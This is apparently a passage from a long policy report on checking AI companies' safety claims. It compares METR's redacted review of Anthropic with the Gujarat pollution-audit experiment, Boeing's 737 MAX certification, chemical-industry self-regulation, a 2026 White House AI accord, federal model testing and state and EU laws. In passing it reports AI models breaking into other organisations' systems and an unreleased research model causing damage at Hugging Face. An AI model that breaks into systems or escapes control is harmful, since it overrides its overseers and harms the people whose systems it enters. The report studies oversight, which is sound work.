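It is also unclear whether the declaration hurt Anthropic. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic's share sale could be the largest ever, and investors may have seen faster research as a reason to buy.

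### What readers must take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This was a clear improvement on the four-company report, where METR decided whether a redaction was worth mentioning.

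METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redactions included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but they cannot examine much of the evidence on the questions that matter most for the future, which are how far AI caused the acceleration and what might stop it.

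Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain what to make of it. A trustworthy witness would be enough if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, but here other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

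Cotra had raised a more general version of this problem in September, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they do not make standard claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can work on private accounts because they all apply the same public accounting rules. METR has no such rules, so readers who cannot see the evidence also cannot tell whether METR applied a sensible standard to it.

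Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That reason deserves some weight, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might well make the AI race more dangerous. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive as well as useful to other labs. Anything that would help a rival catch up is also worth money to Anthropic, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the company's lead.

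Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR criticised these redactions anyway, which is good evidence of its independence. But readers do not know whether it held back other criticisms, as it admits to having done in the four-company report.

A legislature is in a stronger position because it does not depend on a company's goodwill. Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all, backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the company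 broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. White did not offer the committee a confidential reading, which would have let MPs see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

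## Factory audits in Gujarat and the Boeing 737 MAX: who pays and who checks

METR is unusual in taking no money from the companies it reviews. A company that needs a financial audit or a pollution report normally chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor is independent if her income and future work do not depend on what she reports. Most auditors don't meet that standard, because a client who dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market in which the audited firm did not hire its auditor directly. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test another arrangement on several hundred factories.

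### How the old audits worked

The Gujarat High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to have failed. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To limit the conflict of interest, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required its teams to get a new certificate every two years, and let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

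These safeguards did little good. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A real audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The regulator did not trust the reports, so it only skimmed them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator was not acting on them, but the court did not do so.

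### The experiment

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a real audit and a small profit.
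- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never being re-checked.

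The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

### What the auditors had been inventing

The clearest evidence concerns fine dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did.

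The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit, but the re-checks did not. If the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or the government setting the limit at a level most of them already met, it would have appeared in both. The re-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, apparently because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to go and measure a much lower one.

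| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors under the new system still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

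Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so the researchers had not simply recruited more honest auditors, and the firms were able to measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to.

### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed the plants again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the average effect. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were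 genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. When an inspection found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power less than 10% of the time. For plants more than ten times over, it did so more than 70% of the time.

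Under either system, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some probably need the others to work. For example, if a central fund pays but plants still choose their auditors, they can keep picking lenient ones. If the fee rises but nobody checks the audits, an auditor can take the extra money and keep inventing numbers.

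The evidence about two parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, with no such jump in the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system after a surprise re-check, so the fear of another re-check may by itself have improved accuracy.

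The higher fee alone probably did little to stop auditors from inventing readings. The researchers estimated that proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who kept inventing them would usually have made more money, at least until she was caught.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They included the extra costs to auditors and the regulator, but for the plants they counted only the cost of pollution-control equipment, not the cost of running it. They also warned that two years may be too short a test, because the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

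### Boeing's assumption about pilots

The auditors in Gujarat at least worked for a different company from the one they audited. When Boeing sought approval for its 737 MAX airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do part of the checking.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing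 all 346 people on board.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the company assumed pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it immediately with the ordinary controls, and then follow a memorised procedure, which included switching off the motor that moved the tail. Boeing also assumed that none of this would take exceptional skill. On that basis it rated the failure "major", the second-lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The grade decides how much protection the design, the procedures and the training must provide.

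Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but it made the test too easy by reproducing only the movement of the tail. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake, to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall, and brings up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the real flights had to make sense of all of these at once.

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The day before, a different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches to cut the power, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. The flight data suggest that they turned the power back on shortly before MCAS acted for the last time. The NTSB concluded that all three crews had responded differently,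 and that none had responded as Boeing had assumed.

### Who knew

The assumption was public in general terms, since FAA guidance said that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls. But outsiders could not test it against MCAS, because most pilots did not know MCAS existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows how much people inside Boeing knew. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is much harsher than the NTSB's, but many of its main findings rest on Boeing's own emails and records.

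| When | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing told it |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training | No evidence that Boeing's representative told it |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speed | Hours later, officials unaware of the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
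| June 2016 | An employee raised concerns about faulty sensor data after a test flight, and colleagues dismissed them | The employee did not tell it |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | It learned this only after the first crash |

The 2012 simulator result contradicted federal guidance, which assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. One slow response does not show how often airline pilots would be slow, but this was a professional test pilot, and the result called for more tests. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Yet Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved the more powerful MCAS, he had not known of the finding, or that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly. After the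 redesign, pilots reassessed the danger in a simulator and Boeing kept the "major" rating, but it did not redo its analysis of what single or combined failures could do.

At least four of the people who knew about the ten-second response were "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf. None of them appears to have told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share the result, and the House committee accepts that not every such silence broke the regulations. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Unlike auditors in Gujarat, who might lose a client by telling the truth, these representatives had to worry about their own employer.

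The FAA's own staff had similar doubts about their managers. In a draft survey from 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including one about lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

### Airbus and the price of pilot training

Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines time and money. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

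Teal called avoiding simulator training a "design objective", and it affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed speed indicator that could be compared with the measured airspeed. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have required simulator training. The plan to play down MCAS dates from the same year.

Boeing announced in 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not provisionally agree until August 2016, and it estimated that the computer course it approved would take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked for simulator training in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 opposed it and talked at least one of them out of it. "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$," he wrote to a colleague. Boeing would have put that saving at risk if it had told the FAA that a Boeing test pilot needed more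 than ten seconds.

### Between the two crashes

A few days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions on what to do if a faulty sensor caused the nose to pitch down. Neither set of instructions named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December 2018 the FAA calculated that if MCAS were left as it was, there could be 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the fleet. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. According to the House committee, the FAA repeatedly said that it did not have the data to justify grounding the MAX.

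Stating a risk over a fleet's lifetime can make a few months' delay look safe. If the fleet flew for 30 years and had fifteen crashes at a steady rate, there would be one every two years on average, and the chance of at least one in the next three months would be about 12%. The chance in early 2019 would have been lower because Boeing had yet to build most of the fleet, but even a small fraction of 12% is a very high risk for a modern airliner.

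The FAA was also counting on pilots to follow the November instructions promptly, so the aircraft's safety again depended on the assumption that the first crash had cast doubt on. In the same month as the estimate, Boeing told the FAA that it had never tested how pilots would cope with the combination of failures that could set off MCAS. The FAA found that this did not break its rules. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

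Boeing argued that pilots needed only to read printed material about MCAS. On 1 March 2019 the FAA warned that this might not be enough. Nine days later the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the regulations. The NTSB's findings support them on the assumptions about pilots, which it also found consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. The defence does not cover the broken sensor warning. Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft with that fault and planned to fix it in 2020. The FAA later said that the warning was not necessary for safety but had to work because it was part of the approved design.

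The safety board addressed its seven recommendations to the FAA because manufacturers were still using the same process to certify other aircraft. It wanted Boeing and every other manufacturer to consider all the alarms a failure might set off before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop proper methods of testing such assumptions and write them into its rules. The FAA and the industry had known about this weakness since at least 2002, when their joint study found that the existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

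### The chemical industry without penalties

The FAA could ground an aircraft, but the US chemical industry tried to improve its conduct through a programme with no explicit sanctions for members who fell short. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In a chapter published by the US National Academies, Nash explains that associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

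A shared reputation gives every company a reason to want the others to behave well, but a much weaker reason to behave well itself. Suppose 200 companies benefit equally from their industry's good name. If one spends $1 million on cleaner production, and this improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $10 million, that company gets only $50,000 of the benefit. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this free-rider problem along with adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that a self-regulation scheme may attract the companies with the most to hide, and moral hazard means that members may make less effort once they have its protection.

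Supporters of such programmes expect companies to adopt good practices anyway, because they copy their peers and want their approval. Critics expect some members to take the credit without doing the work. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested both predictions on Responsible Care, and their results favoured the critics. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. However, they studied only one programme, which had no sanctions, so they could not measure how much sanctions would have helped.

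*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that Lenox attributed the industry's overall fall in pollution mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, though a company could easily have cited the fall as proof that the programme worked. The article also reported a defence of the programme, which was that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. This was a real change, but the outside verification was for security rather than pollution, the subject of the study.

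King has since argued, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The more successful ones often have third parties check compliance too. He adds that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care improve. Outside checks are a sensible remedy, but the plants in Gujarat had outside auditors from the start, and nearly a third of the readings were false until the plants could no longer choose and pay their auditors.

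## The 2026 White House accord and the government's AI testing centre

On 29 September 2026, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies' promise is similar to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no explicit penalties for members who fell short.

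The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Only five of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments signed the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon were among those that did not.

### Four layers of checking

The accord deals mainly with how companies supervise themselves. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

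- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

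The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that companies had already promised in 2023 to have outside security testing before release. The new accord improves on this by also covering training and by calling for the auditor to examine the company's procedures as well as its models. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had scored zero on internal audit, so the accord also addresses a weakness that companies could easily have fixed already.

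But none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model, and none requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused the models. Those agencies might catch a criminal, but they would not normally act against a company because its board committee had failed to meet. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers.

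### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names the director of national intelligence as the task force's leader and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The table lists the promises Stan took from the White House's statement, with the main questions they leave open.

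| Deadline | What each company promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor | Who picks and pays the auditor, what it may see, what it must publish and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
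| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether all six companies will use the same standards |
| 31 January 2027 | To "aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach, or does not meet |

Each company hires its own auditor, so it will presumably also choose and pay that auditor. Factories in Gujarat did the same, and nearly a third of their readings were false. A company could keep the December promise with an auditor who reads only the documents it provides and reports only to the board. METR, by contrast, won the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important.

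The deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. Those standards are "internal", so a company might do well in its first audit because it chose easy ones. An audit with no end date could easily describe controls around models the company has already replaced.

Two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that she also wanted measurement standards, a way to notify relevant outsiders of failed checks, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibility. The accord partly meets the last two by making the board committee responsible for repairs, but it creates no way to notify outsiders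 of failed checks.

The deadlines still make the accord easier to judge than the 2023 commitments were. In January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, and a refusal to answer would be informative. As of early December, none of the deadlines had arrived, so the promises were untested.

### A first step or a substitute for law?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as a start and said it would not be the only thing the companies did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text allows for the measures to become law.

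There is a good practical argument for starting this way. Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A law written now could oblige companies to run the wrong tests for years, whereas companies that write their own standards can revise them in weeks. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House AI task force's proposals.

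However, the administration may not want a second step. Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Basu writes that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as "mission accomplished". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm.

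Congress was deadlocked before the accord, so the accord did not displace a federal law that was about to pass. But the signatories agreed to less than some of them had already said they would accept. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI had backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Amodei had also proposed embedding evaluators with the same access as employees. A company risks little by supporting a bill it expects to fail, but this support makes it hard to argue that compulsory outside evaluation would be too burdensome.

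Courts may impose some of the consequences that the accord lacks. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law on computer access and fraud. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The threat of such claims gives companies a reason to be careful, but people can sue only over harm they know about.

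### The Commerce Department's testing centre

A government that does not trust a company's auditor can test the models itself. It has reason to doubt companies' alarming claims as well as their reassuring ones. One interviewee in Axios' *AI+ Government* argued that companies have good reason to raise alarms but also profit from advertising how capable their models are, so the government needs to be able to evaluate those models.

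The US government's AI testing centre is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It develops guidelines that federal agencies can use to evaluate AI, and it has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on standards for testing models before release, according to a policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

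The centre opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name fits Trump's order, signed on the day of the accord, that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

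In November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this raised concerns about the centre's independence. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre never had METR's kind of independence, because the commerce secretary serves in the president's cabinet. The White House also has an ordinary reason to want test results quickly, especially after several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. But an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect. If a senior official formally orders the centre to delay a finding, Congress can later ask for the order, whereas a telephone call may leave no record.

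The White House also has a stake in the results. Basu writes that Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself, so a finding that a signatory's controls had failed would embarrass him as well as the company. The FAA faced a similar conflict when some of its managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. This is a good reason for the centre to publish its methods and findings on a fixed schedule, though it is not evidence that anyone has altered a test result.

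### Secret tests under Executive Order 14409

The government's most sensitive tests belong to other agencies. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Federation of American Scientists describes the procedure as follows:

1. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA) acts for the Department of War. NIST and some White House officials advise.
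2. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to such a model before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer releases the model first to "trusted partners", which may include companies that run critical infrastructure.

Under the order, NIST is only an adviser and its testing centre has no role of its own. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer Axios' questions about this in June.

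The procedure is voluntary. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order explicitly creates no licence or approval requirement. An earlier, unsigned draft would reportedly have required vetting before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later version was voluntary but gave the government 90 days of access to models, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cut this to 30.

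Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. But the memo points out that the NSA both helps to write the standard and decides alone which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. A mistake would either delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without extra safeguards. Developers also cannot see the tests or tell whether the agency treats their rivals the same way, so some may decide that taking part is not worth the trouble.

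The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should run the tests and report to the NSA, which would still make the decision. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, which removes the conflict of interest that spoiled the audits in Gujarat.

Having a research centre test models as well as the NSA would help, but the benefit would be limited because both would use the same classified tests. Suppose each would miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only one time in a hundred, but a flaw in the shared tests would mislead them both. The research centres would be independent of the companies but not of the government, since they get their funding from agencies that carry out the order. Their reports would also be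 classified, so the public would still not see the results.

The order is also narrow. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with less attention to broader AI safety. The government's 30 days come before a release, so a model the company keeps for itself may never reach the testers. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so this procedure would probably not have caught it.

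### What the White House and the companies agreed in private

By August the administration had turned the order into a detailed framework. The consultant Alex Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that officials reviewed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. In return for early access, the government offered to protect the companies' intellectual property and to follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats. The threshold remained classified.

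The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the safety measures under discussion as secret. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", and the companies were offering ideas that would let them keep their federal contracts. These contracts may explain why a company would submit to a voluntary test. They also give the government a reason to be lenient, since officials who have bought a model for their own departments will be reluctant to announce that it is dangerous.

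### An industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a body of their own to test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht reports that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Most firms that sell securities to the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An AI body with the same powers would be much stronger than Responsible Care was when King and Lenox studied it. If companies could leave whenever they disliked a result, the body would have little more power than METR, which let companies withdraw from its four-company study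 without public notice.

Only Congress or a regulator can make membership compulsory. The companies could create a useful testing laboratory themselves, but they would need the government's help to make it a regulator. The proposal is therefore a weaker alternative to legislation than it first appears.

Musk suggested in September that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones should test each other's models before release. A rival has the skill to find faults and, unlike a paid auditor, a commercial reason to look hard for them. It also has a reason to exaggerate its findings or copy what it learns. Two companies that expected to test each other repeatedly might tacitly agree to be lenient. A neutral body could reduce these problems by assigning the testers and publishing the results in a common format.

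### A reassurance that the public could not check

The White House's statement on the 3 December meeting also mentioned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet messages and payments secret. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the task force and the companies had repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

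That wording could also describe a threat that arrives later or affects fewer people. Outsiders cannot test the claim without knowing which algorithms the discoveries concern and how much computing power an attack would take.

A company that finds a weakness in cryptography has good reason to tell governments first and keep the method secret, because criminals could use a published method to attack systems before anyone had time to repair them. Government cryptographers can also assess the mathematics themselves, so their opinion is worth more than a developer's assurance, but the public has to take that opinion on trust.

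Even an expert who saw the details would find it hard to confirm that a threat is not immediate, because that depends partly on how soon someone else's model makes the same discovery. The expert can't work that out from the mathematics, and another developer might make the discovery without telling anyone.

Cryptographers have ways to support a claim while keeping the method secret. A company can publish a digital fingerprint of its full write-up, which reveals nothing about the method but can later prove that the text hasn't changed. If an attack is practical, the company can decrypt a message that an independent mathematician has encrypted, although this would show which algorithm is weak.

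## Safety frameworks with legal force: California, New York and the European Union

No outsider can force the six companies that signed the White House accord to keep it, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act make safety frameworks a legal duty. California's lawmakers found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the main developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The lawmakers therefore kept the frameworks and added penalties, though each company still writes its own framework.

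California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment negotiated with legislators (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text repeats most of SB 53's wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

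### What each law requires

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Under the Code, summaries of safety documents where these help to manage the risk |
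| What they file | Summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Under the Code, the framework and a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
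| Protection for employees | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

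Both American laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

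Developers must publish the report on a new model by the day of release. They must summarise their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report, so developers must now publish some of what they used to publish by choice. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

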